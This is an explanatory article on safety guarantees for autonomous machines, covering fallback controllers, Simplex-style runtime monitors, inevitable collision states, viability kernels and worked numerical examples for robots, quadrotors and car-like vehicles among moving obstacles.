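# Inevitable collision states and environments without a universally safe fallback

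## What a fallback guarantee promises and what it assumes

Autonomous machines often have two controllers. The main controller drives the car, flies the drone or walks the robot, and it is usually too complicated for anyone to prove that it will never do something dangerous. The second controller, called a fallback or backup policy, is simple, and its designers have proved what it does. It takes over when the main controller is about to cause harm, and it brakes, hovers or circles. Much of what engineers can guarantee about autonomous machines depends on the fallback. The guarantee is that, whatever the main controller does, the machine can switch to the fallback in time and will stay safe from then on.

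Some machines have no fallback that is always safe. A walking robot falls over when its motors stop, an aeroplane cannot pause in mid-air, and a car can stop somewhere that being stationary is dangerous. A machine can also enter what the roboticist Thierry Fraichard calls an inevitable collision state, from which every possible trajectory ends in a crash, so no fallback helps.

### A car and a wall

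The state of a car rolling towards a wall is everything about the car that matters for its future motion. Here that means position and speed, though a fuller account would also include heading and remaining energy. The control is what the driver or computer can choose at each moment, which for a car means how to use the pedals and steering wheel. A sequence of these choices produces a trajectory, the path of the state through time. A planner that checks three seconds ahead for harm has a horizon of three seconds. Its conclusions hold only under its model of the future, which here assumes that the wall stays where it is.

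To call a state safe, one has to know that the system will avoid harm at all later times, as well as now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has violated no constraint, but it will hit the wall in about fourteen milliseconds. To reason about safety at all later times, control theorists use the invariant set, a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside.

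The parked car with its brake on is the simplest example of an invariant set. A much larger one contains every state from which full braking stops the car short of the wall. If the car brakes fully from any of these states, it stays in the set because it can still stop in time. Invariance depends on the controller as well as the car. If the driver accelerates instead of braking, the car soon leaves the set.

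### The monitor and the switch

A monitor usually sits between the main controller and the motors. It checks each command before it takes effect and either passes it on or switches control to the fallback. The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) links the architecture's growing importance to controllers that use machine learning. Related designs are called run time assurance, safety filters and shielding.

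In Simplex, as *Certified Control* (2021) describes it, the designer defines a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the verified controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The smaller region matters because machines have inertia. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a monitor cannot check only whether the next state is safe, because by the time it detects an unsafe one, it may be too late to recover.

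The attraction is that nobody has to prove anything about the main controller, so its makers can update it every week without redoing the safety proof. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the same filter can work with conventional planning software, a trained network or a human operator without altering any of them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems.

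Such a system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, after he passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the unverified controller was the human pilot. The pull-up is a limited fallback, because it leaves the aircraft in flight on a clear course and somebody has to fly it from there.

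### Why a short check is enough

The standard example for the stronger claim, that the system stays safe forever, is a quadrotor among fixed obstacles. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) use this example in *gatekeeper* to explain what a fallback is. The quadrotor's fallback is to stop and hover in place.

Suppose the quadrotor flies at 6 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs two seconds and 6 metres to stop. The planner proposes a command ten times a second. The monitor computes where the quadrotor would be after following the command for a tenth of a second, then simulates the fallback from that point, with the quadrotor braking and then hovering. If the simulated path touches nothing and ends in a hover, the monitor allows the command.

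Suppose a pole is 7.1 metres ahead and the planner commands full speed straight towards it. After one step the pole would be 6.5 metres away, which is enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At the next step the same command would leave 5.9 metres, which is too little, so the monitor rejects it and the fallback brakes. If the fallback stays in control, the quadrotor stops half a metre short of the pole. The quadrotor need not stop, though, because the planner regains control as soon as it proposes a turn that passes the check.

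The general rule takes a few symbols. Write $f(x,u)$ for the state that follows when the machine is in state $x$ and receives command $u$, and $\pi(x)$ for the command the fallback would give. Let $S$ be the set of states in which no harm is occurring, and let $T$, inside $S$, be an invariant set of the fallback; for the quadrotor, $T$ is hovering clear of obstacles. A state is recoverable if the fallback, started there, stays in $S$ and reaches $T$ within $N$ steps. With $R$ for the set of recoverable states, the switching rule is

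$$u_{\text{applied}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } f(x,u) \in R,\\ \pi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proves that a machine under a rule of this form never leaves the safe states. The argument is an induction:

1. The machine starts in a recoverable state. Bastani has it start in $T$ itself, as a quadrotor does when it begins from a hover.
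2. If the monitor passes the planner's command, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor has just checked exactly that.
3. If the monitor refuses, the fallback acts, and the machine moves one step along a fallback trajectory that was already known to be good. The rest of that trajectory stays in $S$ and ends in $T$. Since $T$ is invariant, the machine can remain there for the one extra step needed to fill the horizon, so the next state is recoverable too.

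Every state the machine visits is therefore in $R$, which lies inside $S$. This holds for all time, even though the monitor checks no more than $N$ steps past the next state, because $T$ is invariant. Without that invariance, the proof fails at step 3.

It also fails if the horizon is too short. If the quadrotor's monitor simulates one second instead of two, each simulation ends with the aircraft still moving at 3 metres per second, and the check establishes nothing about what happens after that. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) uses the same induction with braking sequences and explicitly states that the horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking.

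The controller that supplies the fallback need not be trustworthy if the monitor that checks its plans is. Mehmood and colleagues let an unverified controller propose complete escape plans, and their system stores the last one that passed the check. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the machine continues with the stored one. They tested this on simulated groups of F-16s steered by neural networks. The networks caused a collision without the monitor, but with it fifteen aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

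The guarantee does not cover progress toward a goal. Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor that rejects every command still satisfies the safety theorem. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, show a less extreme version in simulation. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second has to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at 3 metres per second. The robot can stop in three quarters of a second, but the obstacle would still hit it, so its fallback is to drive to a pocket in the side wall and wait there. Two of the three filters they compared kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. The robot got through with the third filter, gatekeeper, which searches for the latest moment at which the retreat would still work.

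### What has to be true of the resting place

The proof is sound, so any doubts are about its inputs. One input is the simulation, where $f$ has to match the real machine or the monitor has to allow for the mismatch. This is harder when the machine can't access its own state directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from the same switching rule but applies it to robots that receive camera images and plan inside a learned model of the world.

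The other input is $T$. The symbol conceals five assumptions, and each of them is false for some machine in ordinary use.

A fallback guarantee assumes that the robot has a resting condition. Bastani holds that most robots of interest have one, such as a quadcopter hovering, a walking robot standing upright or a swimming robot treading water. Some of these conditions are unstable, so a tiny push would end them. Bastani therefore uses a feedback controller that keeps correcting the posture, and computes a region around it within which the correction provably works. The controller needs power, so a walking robot falls down when it is switched off. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot rest in flight, so engineers use a closed path, the loiter circle, which the aircraft can repeat while it waits. A narrow Alpine valley may not have room for the circle. Agrawal and colleagues say the primary limitation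 of their method is that some robots and environments may have no backup controller or backup set.

The machine must be able to reach the resting condition in time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a fallback that halts the robot avoids collisions only from states with enough distance to the obstacle. Even a verified brake cannot help a robot moving in a straight line if it is already too fast to stop in the distance left. The problem is harder for a car-like robot among moving objects, because they may block its path or occupy its stopping place before it arrives. Simulating the escape further ahead helps only to a point, because longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, as Hobbs and colleagues warn.

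The resting place has to remain safe after the system stops there. Fixed obstacles can't make it unsafe, which keeps the quadrotor example simple. Mehmood and colleagues limit the claim that a stop is permanently safe to systems where coming to a stop "is considered safe". If the surroundings move, the designers have to bound how they can move. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. The fire would catch up with a hovering drone, so the fallback is to fly straight away from the front. This works only if the drone is faster than the fire can spread and the designers know the fire's maximum speed. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that every place the sensors report as safe is safe, and that no later measurement contradicts the report. Designers can rarely assume this much for a robot that sees only part of a crowd. People may walk into the robot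 after it has stopped, so the designers may be able to guarantee only that it will be standing still when that happens.

Where no such bound is available, some designers do not claim permanent safety. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that certifies safety only over a fixed planning horizon. The paper's reason is that a robot that knows only what it currently perceives cannot in general certify more without strong assumptions about its future environment. This approach seems more honest when nobody can vouch for $T$, but it is a different guarantee from permanent safety.

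Remaining in a fallback state must not use up a limited resource. The textbook example, a hovering quadrotor, fails this requirement because hovering drains its battery. Remaining energy is part of the state, so the set of hovering states is not invariant: the aircraft leaves it when the charge runs out. Hobbs and colleagues account for fuel in one of their examples, a spacecraft near another spacecraft, by adding the fuel level to the state and forbidding it to fall below zero. Their fallback meets the requirement because the spacecraft can drift on its orbit without thrust. An airliner in a holding pattern burns fuel on every circuit, and a battery-powered robot standing still far from its charger may wait too long to get back. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of aircraft could fall back to flying in separate circles "to allow time for human intervention". Circling can provide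 that time, but only until the aircraft run low on energy.

Finally, the fallback must harm nobody else. The proof covers only the harms written into the definition of $S$, which are usually the machine's own collisions. The designers of the F-16 system therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One do-no-harm rule forbids the automatic pull-up during aerial refuelling, when a second aircraft is attached. Similarly, an automated car may carry out its fallback exactly as verified and still endanger others by stopping in a live traffic lane or across the path of a fire engine.

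## A robot on a line: inevitable collision states and the infinite horizon

A monitor rejects a command when its one fallback would fail, even if another manoeuvre would have prevented a collision. In an inevitable collision state, no manoeuvre can prevent one. Whether a state is an inevitable collision state depends on what the machine can do and how the objects around it will move, not on which fallback the designers chose.

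### Three names for one idea

These states have several names. *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker* (Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, 2008) and *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* (Bekris) both list "obstacle shadow" and "region of inevitable collision" as synonyms.

The obstacle shadow goes back to a 1985 conference paper by the computer scientists John Reif and Micha Sharir. The later journal version, *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, considers a body that must reach a given place at a given time while obstacles move along known paths. The body has a top speed but no inertia, so it can change its velocity instantly. Reif and Sharir treat time as one more dimension. For a body on a line, this gives a plane with position on one axis and time on the other, and at each moment the places the body could have reached form a set of intervals. An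 interval grows at the body's top speed where nothing is in the way and shrinks where an obstacle moves in. If the obstacle moves in too fast, the interval vanishes, and a body still inside it has no free place left to move to.

A computer can do this calculation quickly for a robot on a line. In three dimensions, with rotating obstacles, Reif and Sharir prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard even for a single disc with a speed limit. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

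Zucker (2006), in *Approximating State-Space Obstacles for Non-Holonomic Motion Planning*, credits Steven LaValle and James Kuffner with the phrase "region of inevitable collision". LaValle and Kuffner (2001), in *Randomized kinodynamic planning*, computed trajectories through cluttered surroundings for hovercraft and satellites, which drift. LaValle (2020) also discusses momentum in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook. One of his examples is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane may fly on for some time before it hits anything, but if no sequence of actions can save it, the region includes the whole cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid going in.

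A car that has reached the end of a blind alley and can't back out is not in the region of inevitable collision. It can stop and stay there forever, which counts as a collision-free future as long as nothing else hits it. LaValle calls this being trapped.

LaValle also remarks that for a robot without drift, one that can stop instantly, the region of inevitable collision shrinks to the obstacles themselves. This is true when the obstacles are fixed, but Reif and Sharir's body can also stop instantly, and a moving obstacle can still hit it. A collision can therefore be inevitable because the robot has too much momentum or because an obstacle moves too fast for it to escape.

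Fraichard and Asama (2003) covered these cases with a single definition in *Inevitable collision states*. The definition accounts for the robot's dynamics and for both fixed and moving obstacles. Their name for the idea stuck, at least in robotics. The 2004 journal version applies the idea to a robot that must plan around obstacles it has not yet seen.

### The definition and its two properties

Let $x$ be the present state and let $\tilde u$ be a control trajectory, a complete choice of controls from now on, without end. Write $\mathcal U$ for the set of all control trajectories that the machine can carry out, and $\tilde u(x,t)$ for the state it reaches at time $t$ if it starts in $x$ and follows $\tilde u$. In that state the machine occupies a region of space $A(\tilde u(x,t))$, and object number $i$ occupies the region $B_i(t)$. In the version that Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard use, $x$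 is an inevitable collision state, or ICS, if and only if

$$\forall \tilde u \in \mathcal U \;\; \exists t \;\; \exists i : \quad A(\tilde u(x,t)) \cap B_i(t) \neq \emptyset .$$

Because of the order of the quantifiers, each trajectory may end in a crash with a different object at a different time, and the definition puts no limit on how late the crash may come. Only feasible trajectories count, so a car travelling at 50 miles an hour can't escape by stopping on the spot. The functions $B_i(t)$ are the model of the future, and changing them may turn an inevitable collision state into a harmless one.

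Fraichard and Asama introduced a companion notion, the inevitable collision obstacle. It is the set of states that are inevitable collision states with respect to one given object:

$$\mathrm{ICS}(B_i) = \{x : \forall \tilde u \in \mathcal U \;\, \exists t,\; A(\tilde u(x,t)) \cap B_i(t) \neq \emptyset\}.$$

A planner treats an object's inevitable collision obstacle as the object itself, enlarged to include every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it. For a wall one metre thick, this obstacle extends further out the faster the robot approaches, even though the wall's thickness stays the same.

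The definition is hopeless to compute as it stands, because $\mathcal U$ is infinite and so is each trajectory in it. Fraichard and Asama established properties that make a start possible. Let $\mathrm{ICS}(B_i,\tilde u)$ be the set of states from which one particular trajectory $\tilde u$ hits object $i$. With $B$ for all the objects together,

$$\mathrm{ICS}(B) = \bigcap_{\tilde u \in \mathcal U} \; \bigcup_i \; \mathrm{ICS}(B_i,\tilde u).$$

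The result follows directly from the definition. A trajectory $\tilde u$ from $x$ ends in a collision exactly when it hits at least one object, that is, when $x$ lies in the union over $i$ for $\tilde u$. The state $x$ is an ICS exactly when this happens for every trajectory, that is, when $x$ lies in the intersection of these unions.

Now suppose that a computer tries only some of the trajectories, a subset $I$ of $\mathcal U$. Then

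$$\mathrm{ICS}(B) \subseteq \bigcap_{\tilde u \in I} \; \bigcup_i \; \mathrm{ICS}(B_i,\tilde u),$$

since every further trajectory in an intersection can remove states but never add any. A program that tries ten manoeuvres may condemn a state that an eleventh would have saved. It will not approve a state from which there is no escape, so its mistakes are on the safe side. Algorithms for car-like robots depend on this property. So, in effect, does the quadrotor's monitor, for which $I$ contains the fallback and nothing else.

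The union has to stay inside the intersection. Bekris points out that working out the inevitable collision obstacle of each object separately and then merging them generally gives too small a set. For example, a robot might be at rest on a track with a wall 10 metres behind it and an object approaching from 100 metres ahead at 5 metres per second. The robot could avoid the wall alone by standing still, and the object alone by reversing at 5 metres per second, if it can go that fast. Together they crush it within 22 seconds. Bekris describes a method by Kuffner and collaborators that merges the separate sets anyway, for speed, and may therefore report an ICS as safe.

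### The other side of the viability kernel

Control theorists had a name for the complementary set, the viability kernel, which comes from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. It is the set of states from which at least one trajectory stays within the constraints for ever. If the constraint is "no collision", a state is in the kernel when some $\tilde u$ touches no object at any time, which is the negation of the definition above. Every state is therefore either in the kernel or an ICS. Kalisiak and van de Panne (2007), in *Faster Motion Planning Using Learned Local Viability Models*, group nonviable states, the region of inevitable collision and ICS under one heading, and on their project page, *Motion planning with viability filtering* (2007), they call viability and ICS different sides of the coin. They wanted to make planning faster, since a planner that recognises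 nonviable states need not search among them.

Moving objects complicate the match a little, because the standard theory uses constraints that do not change with time. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard thought it unclear how to extend viability kernels to several moving objects. The project page suggests making time part of the state, as Reif and Sharir had done. A moving object then becomes a fixed shape in space and time.

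Comparing a simple fallback's recoverable states with the kernel shows how restrictive the fallback is. Any fallback's recoverable states lie in the kernel, because following the fallback is one way to stay safe for ever. In the kernel's other states, the monitor intervenes even though a cleverer manoeuvre would have succeeded. If a quadrotor's only fallback is to brake, these include every state from which it could still swerve round the pole but not stop in front of it.

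A robot that starts outside the ICS set can remain outside it. From such a state, some endless trajectory avoids every object, and from any later state on that trajectory the robot can keep avoiding them by continuing along it. But the robot's computer still has to find the trajectory in time, whereas a fallback is available from the start.

### A wall, then something coming the other way

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) considers one of the simplest possible robots, a point on a line with limited speed and acceleration. He assumes it has complete knowledge of how everything else will move. He reasons that if a precaution is necessary even with perfect information, a robot with less information presumably needs it too.

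Suppose first that the robot moves at speed $v$ towards a wall and can brake at $a$. It stops after a time $v/a$, having covered

$$v\cdot\frac{v}{a} - \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{v}{a}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If it is any closer to the wall, its state is an ICS, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. At 20 metres per second, the limit is 40 metres. On the far side of the wall, moving away from it, the robot is safe at any speed.

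Replace the wall with an object that approaches at constant speed $w$. Stopping no longer suffices, because the object keeps coming. The robot has to brake to a standstill and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object is following. The calculation is easiest from the object's point of view. The gap closes at $v+w$, and the robot can reduce that closing speed at a rate of at most $a$. This is the wall problem again with $v+w$ in place of $v$, so the robot needs a gap of at least

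$$\frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}.$$

When $w$ is 5 metres per second, the limit is 22.5 metres, more than twice the distance for the wall. The robot rolls forward 10 metres in the first two seconds and backs up 2.5 metres in the third. By then the object has travelled 15 metres, and the two just touch, moving at the same speed.

If they start half a metre closer, at 22 metres, the best the robot can do is brake and then reverse at full power. The gap after $t$ seconds is then $22 - 15t + 2.5t^2$ metres.

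| Time (s) | Robot's position (m) | Object's position (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 17 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 9.375 | 9.5 | 0.125 |
| 2.55 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 0 |

After two seconds the robot has stopped with 2 metres to spare and appears safe. By 2.5 seconds it is reversing, but the gap has shrunk to 12.5 centimetres, and the object hits it at about 2.55 seconds. Every other choice leads to an earlier crash. If the robot holds its speed, for example, the object hits it after 1.47 seconds.

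A monitor with a horizon of 2.5 seconds would simulate the best manoeuvre, find no collision and approve the state. Checking again a moment later would not help, because the collision was already unavoidable at the first check. Fraichard's general rule is based on the latest time at which the collision can occur. A planner with a shorter horizon may choose a state from which there is no escape, because one of the trajectories is clear within that horizon.

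With these numbers, a horizon of three seconds is long enough to detect every such state, because by then the robot has matched the object's speed and the gap has stopped shrinking. In this example, the engineers need only choose a horizon at least that long.

But suppose the robot can reverse at no more than 4 metres per second. Even at that speed, the object gains 1 metre on it every second. On an endless line the object eventually catches the robot however large the gap, so every state with the object ahead of the robot and coming towards it is an ICS. If the robot starts at rest with the object 100 metres away, it needs 0.8 seconds to reach its top reverse speed, by which time the gap is 97.6 metres. The object closes that gap in another 97.6 seconds, so the collision comes after about 98 seconds. A planner that looked only one minute ahead would not detect it.

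If the object starts a kilometre away, the same chase lasts over sixteen minutes, so for any finite horizon the engineers choose, some starting gap puts the collision beyond it. The robot's reversing speed also matters. If it can reverse at 4.9 metres per second instead of 4, the object needs about sixteen minutes to close the original 100 metres, and at 5 metres per second the object never reaches it. A small error in the estimate of the object's speed can therefore change whether the state is classed as permanently safe or as an inevitable collision state, and a simulation of ordinary length would look much the same in both cases.

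### Three criteria, and the robots that broke them

Fraichard draws three safety criteria from the example. When a robot decides how to move, it should

1. consider its own dynamics,
2. consider how the objects around it will behave in future,
3. reason over an infinite horizon.

A robot that ignores its own dynamics may drive at full speed 5 metres from the wall. If it allows for braking but treats the oncoming object as stationary, it will accept a gap of 15 metres when it needs 22.5. A robot that gets both of these right can still accept a gap of 22 metres, which is too short, if it doesn't look far enough ahead in time. ICS avoidance meets all the criteria by construction, because the definition of an ICS covers all feasible trajectories, uses the objects' future positions and sets no time limit.

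Fraichard then applied the criteria to machines already in use. Automated forklifts, the driverless container carriers in Rotterdam's port and the ParkShuttle, a driverless people mover, all followed fixed routes and stopped when a range finder detected something ahead. The stopping manoeuvre usually took into account the vehicle's own dynamics but not the object's movement, and he notes that collisions happened.

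Robots that worked among crowds used more elaborate methods. Rackham, a robot guide at a space museum in Toulouse, used the Nearness Diagram, which charts the distance to the nearest object in each direction from sensor readings and picks a direction from the free sectors. The method works well in cluttered spaces, but it breaks the second criterion because the chart shows only where people are standing at that moment, even if a visitor is about to step into a free sector.

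The Dynamic Window method guided the robots Minerva at the Smithsonian, Rhino in Bonn and Robox at the Swiss national exhibition of 2002. Under this method, a velocity is admissible if the robot could still stop before hitting anything. The method therefore accounts for the robot's dynamics, but it too treats moving objects as stationary and so fails the second criterion. On the line, with the object 11 metres away, it would admit the robot's speed of 10 metres per second because the robot can stop in 10 metres. But the moving object will hit the robot within nine tenths of a second whatever the robot does.

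The Velocity Obstacle method comes closest to meeting all three criteria. Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, define a velocity obstacle as the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision with an object moving at a given velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside this set. An automated wheelchair called MAid used the method in the concourse of Ulm's central station. Fraichard grants that the method meets the first two criteria. In practice, however, its users allow any velocity that would lead to a collision only after some time limit, which violates the third.

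Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard describe the velocity obstacle as a restricted form of ICS that considers only trajectories of constant velocity. Without a time limit, it would therefore rule out every velocity towards a wall, even one a kilometre away. The limit avoids this, but it also makes the method ignore any later collision. For example, suppose the robot can reverse at no more than 4 metres per second, the object is 100 metres away, and the limit is 10 seconds. The method would let the robot drive towards the object at 4 metres per second, because they would still be 10 metres apart after 10 seconds. Bekris finds the same fault in τ-safety, a planning guarantee that rules out collisions for τ seconds but not afterwards.

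### Why nobody was run over

The museum robots and the wheelchair had spent long periods in crowded places without noticeable collision problems, even though their methods violated the criteria. At the risk of being provocative, Fraichard conjectured that this was "because and only because people took care of the collision avoidance". He added that collisions could have happened among blind people.

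This remains a conjecture because he does not count who gave way to whom, but the example on the line makes it plausible. He describes 1 metre per second as a relatively high speed for a Dynamic Window robot, and people commonly walk at about 1.4. In a corridor with no way out at the side, a visitor who keeps walking will reach such a robot, just as in the example where the robot reverses too slowly. No steering method could have guaranteed otherwise, so visitors must sometimes have stopped or stepped aside.

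The words "only because" seem too strong, though. A robot moving at walking pace can stop in a short distance, and in many encounters the robot must have stood still while the visitor walked round it. If the visitor had bumped into it instead, few people would have blamed the robot. Passive safety, a weaker guarantee, builds on that intuition.

If people do most of the avoiding, an analysis that assumes they never react will be far too pessimistic. The object that follows the robot for 98 seconds without slowing down is a poor model of a pedestrian. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, report that among many people or robots the set of possible inevitable collision states is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait in too many situations. They estimate the probability of a collision instead, and the people in their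 model may react to the robot. This gets the robot through the crowd, but it means accepting some chance of a collision. It also makes the safety case depend on Fraichard's conjecture being true. Eight years after making the conjecture, Fraichard still called the matter an open problem in the subtitle of *Motion Safety with People* (2015).

### When a finite horizon is enough

Fraichard allows exceptions to the three criteria. A slow robot can ignore its dynamics, and in static surroundings a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough, as it was for the quadrotor.

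He adds in a footnote that a robot also need not look beyond the moment it reaches its goal, if the goal is safe. Suppose the slow-reversing robot has a siding 50 metres behind it, out of the object's path. It can back up and stop there in about 13 seconds, while the object, starting 100 metres ahead of the robot, needs 30 seconds to reach the siding. Checking 13 seconds ahead is now enough to show that the robot can stay safe indefinitely, whereas checking a minute ahead was not enough on the endless line. The siding plays the same role as the pocket in the hallway wall and the invariant set in the proof for fallbacks.

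For this reason, whether a time limit is safe depends on what the planner is searching for. Bekris explains that a planner may safely limit how far ahead it searches for an escape route to a state already known to be safe. If it finds none within that limit, it rejects the present state, perhaps unnecessarily. But limiting how far ahead it looks for collisions is dangerous if it then treats finding none as proof that the present state is safe.

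With some manoeuvres, a planner can check an endless future in a finite calculation even though the robot never comes to rest. One of Bekris's examples is an aeroplane-like robot that flies in circles. The robot stays inside a disc while it circles, so the planner needs to check only whether anything will enter the disc. An object moving at constant velocity never returns to the half-plane behind it, so the planner can stop checking that object once the whole disc lies in that half-plane.

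Such bounds are not always available. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* computes an approximation of the kernel, first for a static scene and then for moving objects. It concludes that safety cannot in general be ensured for ever, although it does ensure this in two special cases. Bekris's bound also depends on the object's path. If the object may turn round, it could reach the half-plane behind it, and a planner that cannot find another bound has to treat the circling manoeuvre as a collision.

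## A car-like robot among moving objects: computing inevitable collision states

The robot on the line had only a position and a speed, so its inevitable collision states could be worked out by hand. A car needs at least five numbers. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard use two for its position $(x,y)$ and one each for its heading $\theta$, its speed $v$ and the angle $\xi$ of its front wheels. The controls are the acceleration $\alpha$ and the rate $\gamma$ at which the front wheels turn. With $L$ for the distance between the axles, the car moves according to

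$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\quad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\quad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\xi}{L},\quad \dot v=\alpha,\quad \dot\xi=\gamma .$$

All of these quantities except position and heading have limits, and this particular car cannot reverse.

A table with a hundred values for each of the five numbers would have ten billion entries and would be valid for only one arrangement of moving objects. Computing even one entry exactly would require examining infinitely many endless trajectories, which is why Bekris calls the exact calculation infeasible.

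### Which way the errors fall

A program that tests only a few evasive manoeuvres errs on the side of caution. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* warns that if the manoeuvres are poorly chosen, the program may label most states as ICS, leaving the robot very few states it can treat as safe.

Other shortcuts can mistake an inevitable collision state for a safe one. A classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe states will misclassify some new ones, and a planner that simulates its escape manoeuvre for only a limited time can miss a later collision.

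Ordinary motion planners can show that an escape exists by finding one, but a failed search may only mean that the search was too coarse or too short. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* makes this point about most planning algorithms for cars. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, avoid sampling the controls. They start from the obstacles and grow them in the state space, though their algorithm is for static surroundings.

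Which error is cautious depends on how the answer will be used. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, discuss a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act that requires automated cars to have an accident prevention system that gives human life the highest priority when some damage is unavoidable. They interpret this to mean that the car has to determine whether a collision can still be avoided. If it wrongly concludes that a collision is inevitable, it may brace for impact when it could have swerved. A checker that tests only a few manoeuvres makes this kind of mistake. The mistake does little harm when a planner is deciding which states to avoid, but a car already in a state judged to make a collision inevitable should keep looking for a way out.

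### A map in which black means lost

The 2008 checker calculates only the small part of the five-dimensional table needed for one state. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard fix that state's heading, speed and steering angle and vary only the position, which gives a two-dimensional slice of the state space. They also assume that the robot is a disc, so they can enlarge every object by the robot's radius and treat the robot as a point.

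Within a slice, a manoeuvre has the same shape wherever the car starts. Let $d_j(t)$ be the car's displacement after it has followed manoeuvre $j$ for a time $t$, and let $B_i^+(t)$ be the enlarged object $i$ at that time. A car that starts at $p$ hits the object at time $t$ exactly when $p+d_j(t)$ lies in $B_i^+(t)$. The starting points from which manoeuvre $j$ ends in a collision with object $i$ are therefore

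$$\bigcup_{t\ge 0}\left(B_i^+(t)-d_j(t)\right).$$

On the map, this is a stripe that begins at the object and usually extends to infinity. If the car brakes to a stop in 10 metres, for example, the far part of the stripe is the object's future path shifted back by 10 metres. When the object moves at constant velocity, that part is straight, so the program can draw it without simulating the object's motion indefinitely.

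The check has five steps:

1. Choose the manoeuvres. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard use a fixed set of hard braking manoeuvres and one imitating manoeuvre for each moving object. To imitate an object, the car steers and changes speed until it has the object's velocity, then copies its motion. The gap between the two stays constant from then on, so they can't collide later.
2. For each manoeuvre and each object, draw the stripe.
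3. For each manoeuvre, merge the stripes of all the objects. This gives the positions from which the manoeuvre fails.
4. Find the positions from which every manoeuvre fails.
5. See whether the car's own position is one of them.

Merging and intersecting arbitrary shapes is slow on an ordinary processor, so Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard do steps 3 and 4 with colours on a graphics chip. The map starts white, and each manoeuvre removes part of the colour wherever its stripes fall. With three manoeuvres, one could remove red, another green and the third blue. If two objects block the first manoeuvre, the program removes red twice, which has the same effect as removing it once. A point turns black only if all three manoeuvres fail there. The last step is to read the colour of one pixel.

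In tests on a thousand random states for each number of objects, the checker took 1.6 milliseconds per state with one object and 13.2 with five, on a laptop of the period. A robot that chooses a command every tenth of a second could therefore check seven candidate states among five objects in that time. In simulation, a car sampled commands and took the first one that led to a state outside the ICS set.

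The method is fast partly because it computes the manoeuvres in advance for rounded values of heading, speed, steering angle and object velocity. Bekris points out that, because of this rounding, the method no longer reliably errs on the side of caution. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, but at 10.4 metres per second it needs 10.8. If the program rounds the higher speed down to 10, it will accept a braking manoeuvre that starts 10.5 metres from a wall, and the car will hit the wall. A safety margin could cover the difference, or the program could recalculate the manoeuvres for each state, which takes longer.

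The checker also works for a simulated spaceship among asteroids. The spaceship has six state variables and can thrust only forwards, and the checker computes its manoeuvres as it runs. The checker had no manoeuvre that imitated asteroids moving in circles, but this only made it more conservative.

### Ten minutes among twenty-three objects

A year later Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2009), in *Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, built a complete avoidance method, ICS-Avoid, on the checker and compared it with two others. The commands ICS-Avoid tries always include the opening moves of the manoeuvres used to check the present state. If that state passed the check, at least one of those manoeuvres was free of collisions, and its opening move leads to a state from which the rest of the manoeuvre is still collision-free. This is the induction behind the fallback guarantee, with several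 fallbacks to choose from instead of one. A method that only samples commands at random or on a grid may miss the safe one.

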